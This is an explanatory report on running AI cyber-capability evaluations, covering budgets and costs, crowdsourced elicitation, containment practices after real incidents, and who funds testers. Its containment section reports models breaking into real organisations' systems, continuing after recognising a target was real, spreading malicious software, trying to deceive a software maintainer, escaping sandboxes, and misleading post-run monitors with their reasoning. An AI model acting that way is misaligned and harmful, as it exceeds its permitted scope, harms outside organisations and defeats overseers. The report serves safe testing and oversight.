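For GPT-5.3 Codex, the budget grew 5 times and the horizon 3.4 times, so *k* is about 0.76. For the institute's best models, the budget grew 20 times and the horizon 7 times, so *k* is about 0.65. Each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by about 69% in the first case and 57% in the second. Each value comes from only two budgets, and the studies used different tasks and thresholds, but the values are close enough to be useful for planning. A difference in horizon between two studies may come from their token limits, so these need checking before concluding that one model is better.

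The 14-hour figure calls for some caution because it is longer than any task in the institute's collection and therefore depends on extending the curve past the last data point. AISI had earlier thought that horizons could not be calculated without its usual limit.

Tight token limits also understate progress between models, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, the institute's horizon trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the lower limit, they would double about every three months at the higher one.

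A low token limit affects results on long tasks most. The institute found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work would take billions. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an evaluator has 100 million tokens for that network, ten attempts with ten million each could all fail, while one attempt with the full 100 million might succeed.

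More tokens don't help with every task. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can in hacking by seeing whether an attack got in.

### Choosing a limit

In the institute's tests, success rates rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so steady improvement gets expensive quickly. If each doubling added five percentage points, raising the success rate from 50% to 70% would take four doublings, and each attempt would cost up to 16 times as much.

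Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Imagine that a tester makes ten attempts at each of three budgets:

| Cost per attempt | Successes out of 10 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | $100 |
| $30 | 5 | $60 |
| $60 | 6 | $100 |

Each success costs least with the middle budget. With the lowest budget, the tester stops many attempts that would have worked, and with the highest, the tester pays for long attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their own difficult tasks and recommend looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

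That is the right limit for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal, who cares about value for money, but it may be too low for finding out what a model can do at all. A government with a particular target might pay $100 for a success, and in the example above the highest budget has the highest success rate. A small evaluator can make most of its runs at the economical limit and a few at a much higher one. If the expensive runs get no further, the limit was probably high enough. If they do, the evaluator should present the main result as a minimum.

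### What the runs cost

Prices vary greatly with the model and the target. The figures below come from the institute and Irregular. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the range costs for the first three models, and Help Net Security reports those for Zero Energy.

| Test | Length of a run | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | Up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, always under $60 |
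| Irregular, easier tasks | Up to 1,000 turns | Under $1 on average |
| Irregular, medium and most hard tasks | Up to 1,000 turns | Up to $20 on average |
| Irregular, a few of the hardest tasks | Up to 1,000 turns | Nearly $100 on average |
| AISI range, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 100 million tokens | About $85 |
| AISI range, GLM-5.2 | 100 million tokens | About $46 |
| AISI range, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100 million tokens | $1.19 |
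| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours | $168 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The last two lines are medians. The costs for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are estimated from the developers' advertised prices. The institute ran those models through other providers, so it may have paid a different amount.

A nonprofit that tested four models ten times each on three ranges as demanding as Zero Energy, the institute's hardened company network, would need 120 runs. These would cost $20,160 at $168 each, or $51,480 at $429 each. That is two to five times Lyptus's entire model bill of about $10,000, for a small fraction of the runs. Testing 15 models once on each of 291 tasks takes 4,365 runs, so Lyptus's bill would average about $2.30 per run. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, planned three to five runs per task, which would have brought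 the average well under a dollar.

The estimate of $20,000 to $51,000 could easily be too low. The total depends on the mean cost, which a few very long runs can pull well above the median. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost only about $50, so costs clearly vary a lot between runs on the same network. The medians are also for successful runs, as Mathur notes. A model that can't solve the range may keep trying until it reaches the limit, so failed runs could cost more than successful ones. The engineer will also have to repeat runs that faults interrupt.

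Choosing cheaper models lowers the bill. At the prices in the table, 30 runs each of GPT-6.2 Astra, Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $9,000, less than Lyptus spent. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different ranges, but it shows that a nonprofit can afford to include one or two of the most expensive models if the others are cheap.

On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But DeepSeek's model got much less far on The Last Ones, so it may not be an adequate substitute in an attack of that length, despite its lower price. Downloadable models also save staff time, because the institute's testers met few refusals from them and got past those by retrying a few times.

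New models can also be cheaper to test than old ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost 39% as much as GPT-6 Astra's. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. But evaluators may not save money if they make the next test longer in response.

Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. At the median speeds, GPT-6.2 Astra would take 77 days to do 120 runs one after another, and GPT-6 Astra would take 213 days. Running ten copies of Zero Energy at a time would cut this to about eight days or three weeks, but someone has to host, reset and watch them all. Limits on model use can slow the work further. Outside testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model, according to Axios, and some get only days with it before release. Five days is enough for seven median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on one copy of Zero Energy,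 or two of GPT-6 Astra.

### Paying outsiders to get more out of a model

Elicitation takes staff time, and skipping it can make a model look less capable than it is. InterCode-CTF's developers reported success rates of up to 40% on their collection of hacking puzzles in 2023. A year later, Palisade's staff reached 92% after five weeks of work on the agent. Part of the gain may come from their use of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the puzzles came out.

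Few nonprofits can spend five weeks on every new model, so Palisade tried offering prizes for the work instead. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions from March 2025 in which outside teams entered AI agents they had designed. Hack The Box supplied the challenges and helped run the first event, and Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes.

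The first competition, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges. Palisade chose cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges because an agent could solve them on its own computer without attacking another machine. The organisers tried to set the difficulty so that an earlier Palisade agent would solve about half, but four of the seven competing agents solved 19. The best agent came 20th out of 403 registered teams. Help Net Security places the challenges at the easy end of Hack The Box's scale.

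The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, was harder and much larger, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. Two AI teams entered four agents between them.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans, out of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, built by an outside team | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's older agent | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade's Aider agent | Did not enter | 3 |

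The first result is weak evidence for the power of crowdsourcing, although Petrov and Volkov present it as support. Palisade's own entry, ordinary Claude Code with suitable instructions, solved as many challenges as the best outside agent and finished one place behind it. The second event is stronger evidence. About two-thirds of its challenges required agents to interact with other machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its software to do, and CAI solved four times as many as any Palisade agent. Without the outside team, Palisade would have greatly underestimated what AI could do there.

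The $7,500 prize fund also understates the method's cost. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent, which would cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. They presumably built it for more than one competition, but Palisade still relied on work that somebody had already paid for. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and also solved 19 challenges in the first event, so a couple of days of an engineer's time may be enough for easy puzzles.

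A nonprofit that depends on prizes can't be sure that skilled entrants will take part. Palisade had difficulty finding entrants. It invited nine companies that make AI hacking tools, and none accepted. One of the three researchers and one of the two AI labs it invited accepted. Another company and three individuals volunteered without an invitation.

Competitions also save money because thousands of people provide solving times for free. Using times from Cyber Apocalypse, Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI could solve half of the challenges that took a typical participant about an hour. This one-hour horizon was ten times the one that Peters reported a few weeks later from other tasks. Much of the difference could arise because Peters used the fastest team's time for many of the longer tasks. Free times save a group the $10,000 that Lyptus paid its experts, but the group has to work out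 how skilled the players were and whether they took breaks.

### What a small nonprofit can avoid paying for

Reusing public tasks avoids the cost of building new ones, which is the largest item in the kill-chain budget. Lyptus's budget has no line for building tasks because it didn't build any. A group that wants simulated networks can download AgentCyberRange, and one interested in power systems can use CritBench, which is very cheap to run.

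The next group to measure time horizons may not have to pay experts either, because Lyptus has published its 291 tasks with human time estimates. Testing three new models three times each on every task would take 2,619 runs. At $10 a run, the average in the institute's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, that would cost about $26,000. The group could spend much less by using the high limit only for long tasks. If 50 long tasks cost $10 a run and the other 241 cost $1, the same number of runs would cost about $6,700.

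Salaries are harder to cut because an engineer still has to get other people's software working, check the transcripts for cheating and broken tasks, and work around the models' refusals. Lyptus reused public tasks and still spent two-thirds of its money on its own staff.

The main risk of public tasks is that the answers may already be in the best models' training data, or that the tasks may be too easy for them. Building a private range to avoid this is a poor use of a small budget. The UK institute took five months to build Zero Energy. Even one person at $8,000 a month would cost $40,000 over that time, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range on its first attempt. A nonprofit with money for only one new project would do better to add a few private tasks to a public collection. If models do much worse on the private tasks than on public ones of similar difficulty, they may have memorized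 the published answers.

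## Keeping a test from harming outsiders

An agent that can break into a simulated network may also break into a real one that it can reach. In 2026, models reached real organisations during evaluations run by OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular. Before the first run, a tester needs permission to attack every target and a network that is closed to the internet unless there is a good reason to open it. The tester also needs live monitoring, a quick way to stop a run, and a plan for telling software owners about newly found flaws.

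### How models reached real systems

Irregular built capture-the-flag puzzles that Anthropic used to test its Claude models. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. In four of those six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran.

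While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, including evidence of a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI (2026) reports a similar incident in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models, where a real website again had the same name as the fictional target. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular also ran the environments in an incident that Meta disclosed. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect several labs.

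The AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models in July. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, which the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

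Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In a third kind of failure, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

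| Test | Intended internet access | How the models got online |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's puzzles, with Anthropic and OpenAI models | None | A configuration error left the connection open |
| AISI's ranges | Open | The institute allowed it |
| OpenAI's internal test, Hugging Face incident | None | The models exploited an unknown flaw |

Checking the connection would have prevented Irregular's incidents, and closing it would probably have prevented AISI's. Neither measure would have stopped the models that reached Hugging Face, so a tester also needs safeguards that still work if isolation fails.

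### Before the first run

Attacking a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries, so the tester should list every machine the agent may attack and get the owner's consent in writing. The tester should also check fictional targets. Internet addresses that end in .test or .example are safe because no company can register them.

A test's rules should cover outside accounts, online services and contact with people, as well as list the machines that agents may attack. AISI's prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and some systems that were off limits, but it didn't cover what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

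Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model it has no access. If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim that the model has no access becomes false and can encourage it to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

But prompts alone can't contain an agent. In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often to rely on them.

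A commercial model runs on its developer's computers, so the tester can't cut every connection. Anthropic's solution allows only the connection to the model and keeps the access key outside the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent works). If the key were inside, the agent could steal it and run more copies of the model without supervision. A downloadable model can run on the tester's own machines with no outside connection.

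Anthropic wants testers to verify this set-up before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to look for a way out, under close human supervision and without internet access, and tell it to stop and report if it finds one.

Testers need to check the task itself because agents often look for another route when the intended one doesn't work. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the incident, since agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

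During the runs, a monitor should compare what the agent does with what it is allowed to do. AISI had no monitor built for this. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and the first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

A tester should monitor a model's commands and network traffic as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic tried out new monitors that examine this reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

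AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Ending a run doesn't remove accounts or files that the agent has left elsewhere, so AISI had to work with the software platform GitHub to remove them. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends temporary credentials that testers can quickly cancel, and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown.

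A contained agent can still create a problem by finding a flaw that nobody knew about, as GPT-5.5 did in ComfyUI. The usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, is to tell the software's developer privately and keep the details secret until a fix is available or an agreed deadline passes. The tester should decide in advance who will confirm a flaw, who will contact the developer and who may read the transcripts, which may contain a working attack.

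The test environment itself may have flaws. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents escaped from virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI had asked them to test. OpenAI disclosed and fixed flaws in several of these virtual machine products.

### What changed for outside testers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed external ones by 31 August. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices including the closed sandbox, checks before each evaluation, explicit limits and live monitoring described above. Testers who need internet access must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

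The practices don't apply to customers who use released models with their safeguards on. A nonprofit that buys ordinary access therefore doesn't have to follow them, and one that downloads a model may have no lab checking its set-up. Both should follow them anyway, because a test can do outsiders the same damage whichever kind of model it uses.

OpenAI was less specific about outside testers. On 4 August it promised to review how it agrees the scope of tests, assesses requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping tests, but it didn't say what the new requirements for testers would be. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company would train its most advanced models without live internet access, and warned against relying on sandboxes alone.

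The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. The institute had introduced live monitoring, changed how it designs tests and tightened its control of internet access. Such access used to be standard in these cyber tests, but staff now have to justify it each time.

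Two weeks later, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. If an agent needs a network connection, it should be able to reach only approved addresses, through a gateway the tester monitors.

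The agencies also advise testers to preserve the evidence after an incident and to check that monitoring, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies want reports of near misses as well as incidents. Such reports could help other testers fix a weakness before it causes harm.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the guidance for neglecting the organisations that agents attack. This is only partly fair, because the agencies tell testers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a way for outsiders to report problems. But the advice is for testers and includes little about what a company should do after it finds an agent in its network.

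The guidance may become stricter. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes shared practices that could later inform formal standards, though AISI isn't trying to make them compulsory.

### Isolation and realism

A closed network makes a test less realistic. Real attackers look up documentation, download tools and deceive people, so a model that can't do these things may perform worse than it would in a real attack. AISI judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

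Testers can recover some of the realism offline by installing common attack tools and manuals in advance and by using simulated employees as Irregular does in some of its scenarios. OpenAI has built an offline collection of web pages for its agents and considers live access unnecessary for most evaluation. A small group can't copy much of the web, but it can supply the documentation for the software in its own range.

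Letting agents download software through an intermediary server is riskier than installing it beforehand. In the Hugging Face incident, the models escaped through a flaw in such a server, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

Isolation can also make a result more reliable, because agents can't search the web for published solutions. For most tests of whether a model can take over a network, a closed range is the better choice, as long as the evaluator reports what the range left out. Carter Musheno argues in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that safe tests shouldn't perfectly reproduce sensitive real systems, so evaluators should disclose the limits of their results. If a test needs the live internet, a small nonprofit should probably leave it to an organisation with a security team.

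### What a few people can manage

Closing a network and writing clear rules take little work, but watching long runs is harder. A run on a range like Zero Energy can last nearly two days, and three people can't watch it for that long while doing their other work. They need an automated monitor that can end a run by itself, and somebody on call to respond to its alerts.

In a closed range, the first rule can be that any attempt to contact an address outside the range ends the run. The group should first switch off automatic software updates, which would otherwise set off the monitor.

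A pilot study needs the same precautions as the main one, because doing only a few runs isn't much protection. If a model went beyond its limits in nine of every 43 runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, there would be about a 90% chance of it happening at least once in ten independent runs. AISI's set-up was unusually permissive, so the rate should be much lower in a closed range.

A customer that hires a company to host the range still needs to check it. Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. A customer can test the internet connection from inside each machine and ask the host to record the configuration used for every run. SC Media's commentary recommends such records because a customer may learn months later that part of the host's system was faulty and need to know which runs the fault affected.

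The US agencies recommend that senior leaders approve the risks before a run starts. In a group of three, the person who approves the test may also need the result for a grant report. An outside security specialist could spend a few hours reviewing the set-up and have the authority to delay the first run.

Groups that can't meet these demands can still do useful work by running puzzles that fit on one isolated computer or using a software simulation such as CritBench. A group that borrows real controllers should connect them to simulated machinery, as PLCBench does.

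### What to publish and what to withhold

Evaluators should give readers enough detail to judge a result, including the model version, number of runs, token limit, scoring rules, network access and any safeguards they switched off. They can usually do this without publishing working attacks, unfixed flaws or answers to private tasks.

Transcripts are harder to handle because they may contain stolen passwords or a usable attack. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, but in July it withheld the rest to protect the affected organisations. It has also agreed to let METR investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. A small evaluator could similarly show its unpublished transcripts to a trusted specialist, who could then publish an opinion on them.

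People affected by an incident should hear about it before the public does. Anthropic notified, or tried to notify, the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and published its account three days after that. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report.

Early reports should be cautious about causes. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that the company had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of what they believed. An evaluator can report within days what an agent did, and wait to explain why until somebody has tested the explanation.

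## Who pays for the tests, and on what terms

A nonprofit that gives its results away needs money from donors, a government customer or the AI industry. The largest donor to hacking tests appears to be Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It has recommended about $14.8 million for Palisade Research and for new sets of hacking tasks at five universities and an organisation called Straumli. METR has raised several times as much, but mainly to study what AI agents can do in general.

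### The grants

In November 2023 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for tests of AI agents on difficult real-world tasks. The largest grant for hacking tests from this call went to Stanford, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024). Good Ventures is a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient's recommendation. The money presumably helped pay for Stanford's Cybench puzzles, since Coefficient counts them among the results of the call. The British and American government institutes have both used Cybench to test models before release.

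In the same month, New York University received $2.1 million for a project that Alex Leader helped lead, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024). This was probably the project Leader was already running when he proposed his kill-chain benchmark. By then, Berkeley had money for a benchmark with much the same aim. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025) lists $3.39 million over three years for tests of the full kill chain.

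Groups that never receive these grants benefit from them too. Lyptus Research, for example, used Cybench in its comparison of models with professionals.

Palisade's grants aren't tied to a project. Open Philanthropy recommended the first in 2024, and Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* (2025) lists a slightly larger one the following year. Palisade has also had help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants from donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to Palisade Research's *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* (2025), the fund would match other people's donations up to a limit. The fund made METR a similar offer on top of an ordinary grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*.

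METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organisation TED that pools money from many donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports funding of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to test models for dangerous capabilities. RAND's *Canary* says the project includes biosecurity research, so some of this money is not for hacking tests. METR's *Updates* says donors promised METR about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

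Coefficient has also given RAND gifts that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend as he chose. He gave $6 million to a policy centre, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) reports that he split another $2.5 million between several programmes, including policy training and research on China. The total of $14.8 million excludes these gifts because Coefficient didn't give them for hacking tests.

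Lyptus is at the other end of the scale, having raised $173,000 through Manifund. Peters's *Evaluating Model Attack Selection and Offensive Cyber Horizons* shows that the founder's second grant reached its full target, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists a third grant.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Palisade Research | $1,680,000 | June 2024 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
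| Coefficient Giving | Palisade Research | $1,843,463 | May 2025 | General support | Good Ventures |
| Coefficient Giving | Stanford | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Hacking benchmark | Good Ventures |
| Coefficient Giving | New York University | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Cyber-operations benchmark | Good Ventures |
| Coefficient Giving | Maryland | $1,721,079 over two years | 2023 call | Cybersecurity benchmark | Good Ventures |
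| Coefficient Giving | Illinois | $800,000 | 2023 call | Hacking benchmarks | Open Philanthropy |
| Coefficient Giving | Straumli | $400,000 | 2023 call | Hacking benchmark | Open Philanthropy |
| Coefficient Giving | UC Berkeley | $3,390,000 over three years | June 2025 | Kill-chain benchmark | Good Ventures |
| Coefficient Giving | RAND | $6,000,000 | After July 2024 | Policy centre | Open Philanthropy |
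| Coefficient Giving | RAND | $2,500,000 | May 2025 | Several programmes | Good Ventures |
| Audacious Project | METR and RAND | About $38 million, of which $17 million for METR | October 2024 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | METR |
| Various donors | METR | About $71 million in commitments | February to August 2026 | Autonomy, monitoring, incidents and other work | METR |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR | $120,000, plus up to $428,000 in matching | 2025 | Not stated | Longterm Wiki |
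| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Palisade Research | Up to $1,133,000 in matching | December 2025 | General support | Palisade Research |
| Manifund | Sean Peters (Lyptus) | $32,000 | September 2025 | Move into AI safety research | Manifund |
| Manifund | Sean Peters (Lyptus) | $41,000 | Around the end of 2025 | Time horizons and a related project | Peters |
| Manifund | Lyptus Research | $100,000 | April 2026 | Bridge funding | Manifund |
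| AI Safety Fund | 11 recipients, three of them with hacking projects | Over $5 million in total | 2025 | Safety and security research | Frontier Model Forum |

Universities received nearly three-quarters of the $14.8 million, so most of Coefficient's money for hacking tests has gone into building tasks. The nonprofits that might run those tasks on each new model have received much less.

Governments can spend more. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That is roughly eight times Coefficient's total for hacking tests, though the comparison is loose because hacking is only part of the institute's work. But METR, a nonprofit, has now raised $71 million, more than half of the taskforce's initial funding.

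For METR, money may no longer be the main problem. In 2025 its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that fundraising held back recruitment because labs offered such high pay (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). A year later she told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its successful fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

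### Open calls and general support

In its second call for proposals, which led to the Berkeley grant, Coefficient Giving wanted tasks that would challenge the world's best experts and probably take them days. For hacking, it preferred tests that cover a whole attack and compare a model's score with what particular kinds of attacker can do. It also expected builders to keep some representative tasks private and check whether models did worse on those than on the public ones.

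Applicants first filled in a form, which Coefficient suggested should take no more than an hour. Those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which Coefficient expected to take two to six hours. It aimed to reply within three weeks at each stage. A member of its staff then investigated the best proposals and agreed a budget with the applicants. Most people rejected at the first stage got no feedback. The call has since closed.

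A small group can manage the application under these rules, but three people would struggle to build what Coefficient wanted. A university team with a professor, several students and three years seems more likely to succeed.

A group that receives general support doesn't have to promise a particular test. This suits work on new models, because nobody knows a year in advance which ones will matter. But outsiders can't tell how much of the money pays for testing rather than other work, such as Palisade's policy briefings.

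A matching offer gives a group a reason to find other donors. Palisade would have received none of the $1,133,000 if it had raised nothing from other donors. Matching made up 78% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered METR.

### A regrantor's choice

Manifund's donors can give a budget to specialists, called regrantors, who decide which projects to fund. In 2025 each regrantor had at least $100,000, and Manifund suggested using it for quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to new projects. Manifund publishes the name of the regrantor behind each grant and the reasons for it (Manifund). In total, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000.

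Lyptus began this way. Joel Becker, a METR researcher and regrantor, asked Sean Peters to write a proposal and then provided the full $32,000. He did so because his METR colleagues were more excited about Peters's work than about any other outside work that built on their own.

Peters's second request, on Manifund, had three funding levels: about $11,300 for work until the end of January, $26,700 until the end of February and $41,000 until the end of March. The project needed only $10,500 to go ahead, so a donor could have paid for the first stage and waited for results before giving more. Becker contributed again and called the donation a bet on Peters.

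A regrantor's grant is probably the most realistic funding for a newcomer, because the amounts match the cost of a small study and there is little paperwork. But Peters had already done a study at his own expense, and people at METR knew about it. Someone without such contacts could do equally good work and no regrantor might ever notice.

### The labs' fund

AI companies also pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists backed it from late 2023, and it has received more than $10 million in total. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) invited proposals on cybersecurity and offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Universities, nonprofits, individuals and some companies could apply. The fund's managers wanted realistic tests of AI-driven attacks, and uplift studies that compared AI with other kinds of help, such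 as internet access or an expert coach.

The fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals across several subjects, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body. Three concerned hacking: the Nemesys Insights study of industrial control systems, a Morgan State University comparison of people with and without AI tools, and tests at Illinois of agents that can operate a computer. Illinois has received money from both Coefficient and the labs' fund.

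In the 2024 call, the managers said that the fund was independent of its backers and that critics of those backers could still win grants. That assurance was more credible then, because an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the same four companies, took over the fund.

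The Forum's announcement doesn't explain how the companies stay out of grant decisions. The companies could reduce doubt about this by handing those decisions to a panel with no ties to any lab and publishing its members' names. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems, so whoever defines those problems will have a lot of influence.

### Contracts

A government can commission an evaluator to do a particular piece of work. The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's uplift trial, though neither organisation appears to have published the price. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and it also lists the AI Security Institute among its supporters (METR).

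Labs can hire testers directly, as they do with Irregular, and some nonprofits accept such work too. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, alongside jobs for METR, the British government and an investment firm.

A paying lab might want to delay bad news, and a tester who hopes for another contract might go along with it. A useful report should therefore state who paid, who chose the questions, whether the customer saw a draft and whether it could block publication. The same disclosures matter when a government pays, because it may have its own reasons to want a frightening or reassuring result.

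The question of who pays became more urgent in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need a viable business model. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

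### Rules on lab money

METR publishes strict rules. It takes no money from AI companies, and in METR's *Featured Research* it specifies that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks from the labs' models. Nor can it accept gifts that lab employees make or direct, according to METR's *Why donate?*

METR's rule on donations from lab employees used to be looser. In 2025 Barnes wrote that METR was open to these donations as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR could have relied on lab employees for 40% of its budget under that rule, so the ban is an improvement.

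METR still accepts free tokens from labs, both for its research and for formal evaluations. Barnes herself gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR doesn't appear to have published the tokens' value, which could be large if it makes many long runs. It promises that its assessments of companies will disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, and it could include the tokens' value in those disclosures.

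FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, caps its revenue from AI developers at 10% of its annual total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. The cap includes money from charities that act on a developer's behalf, so a lab can't avoid it by paying through a foundation. FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish what it learns, apart from confidential information. It may withhold findings, such as an unfixed security flaw, to prevent harm, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

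FAR.AI is itself one of the AI Safety Fund's 11 recipients, which shows how hard such rules are to apply. The fund mixes lab money with philanthropic money and its managers have changed, so accountants might disagree about whether the grant counts towards the 10%.

Palisade doesn't appear to have published a rule on lab money. RAND's known funding for this work came from philanthropists and a government, but that doesn't mean RAND has promised to refuse money from labs. A donor who wants such a promise from either organisation should ask for it in writing. A small group without a policy would do better to copy FAR.AI's if it needs paid work, and METR's if it doesn't.

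### Doubts about independence

Palisade depends heavily on Coefficient, whose 2024 grant was larger than everything Palisade spent in that tax year. In December 2025, Palisade had enough money for about seven months. A group in that position would find it hard to publish something its main funder disliked, even if the funder never interfered.

Matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes Palisade less dependent on Coefficient, but it may still depend on people who share Coefficient's concerns. METR is in a stronger position because it names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and Coefficient isn't one of them.

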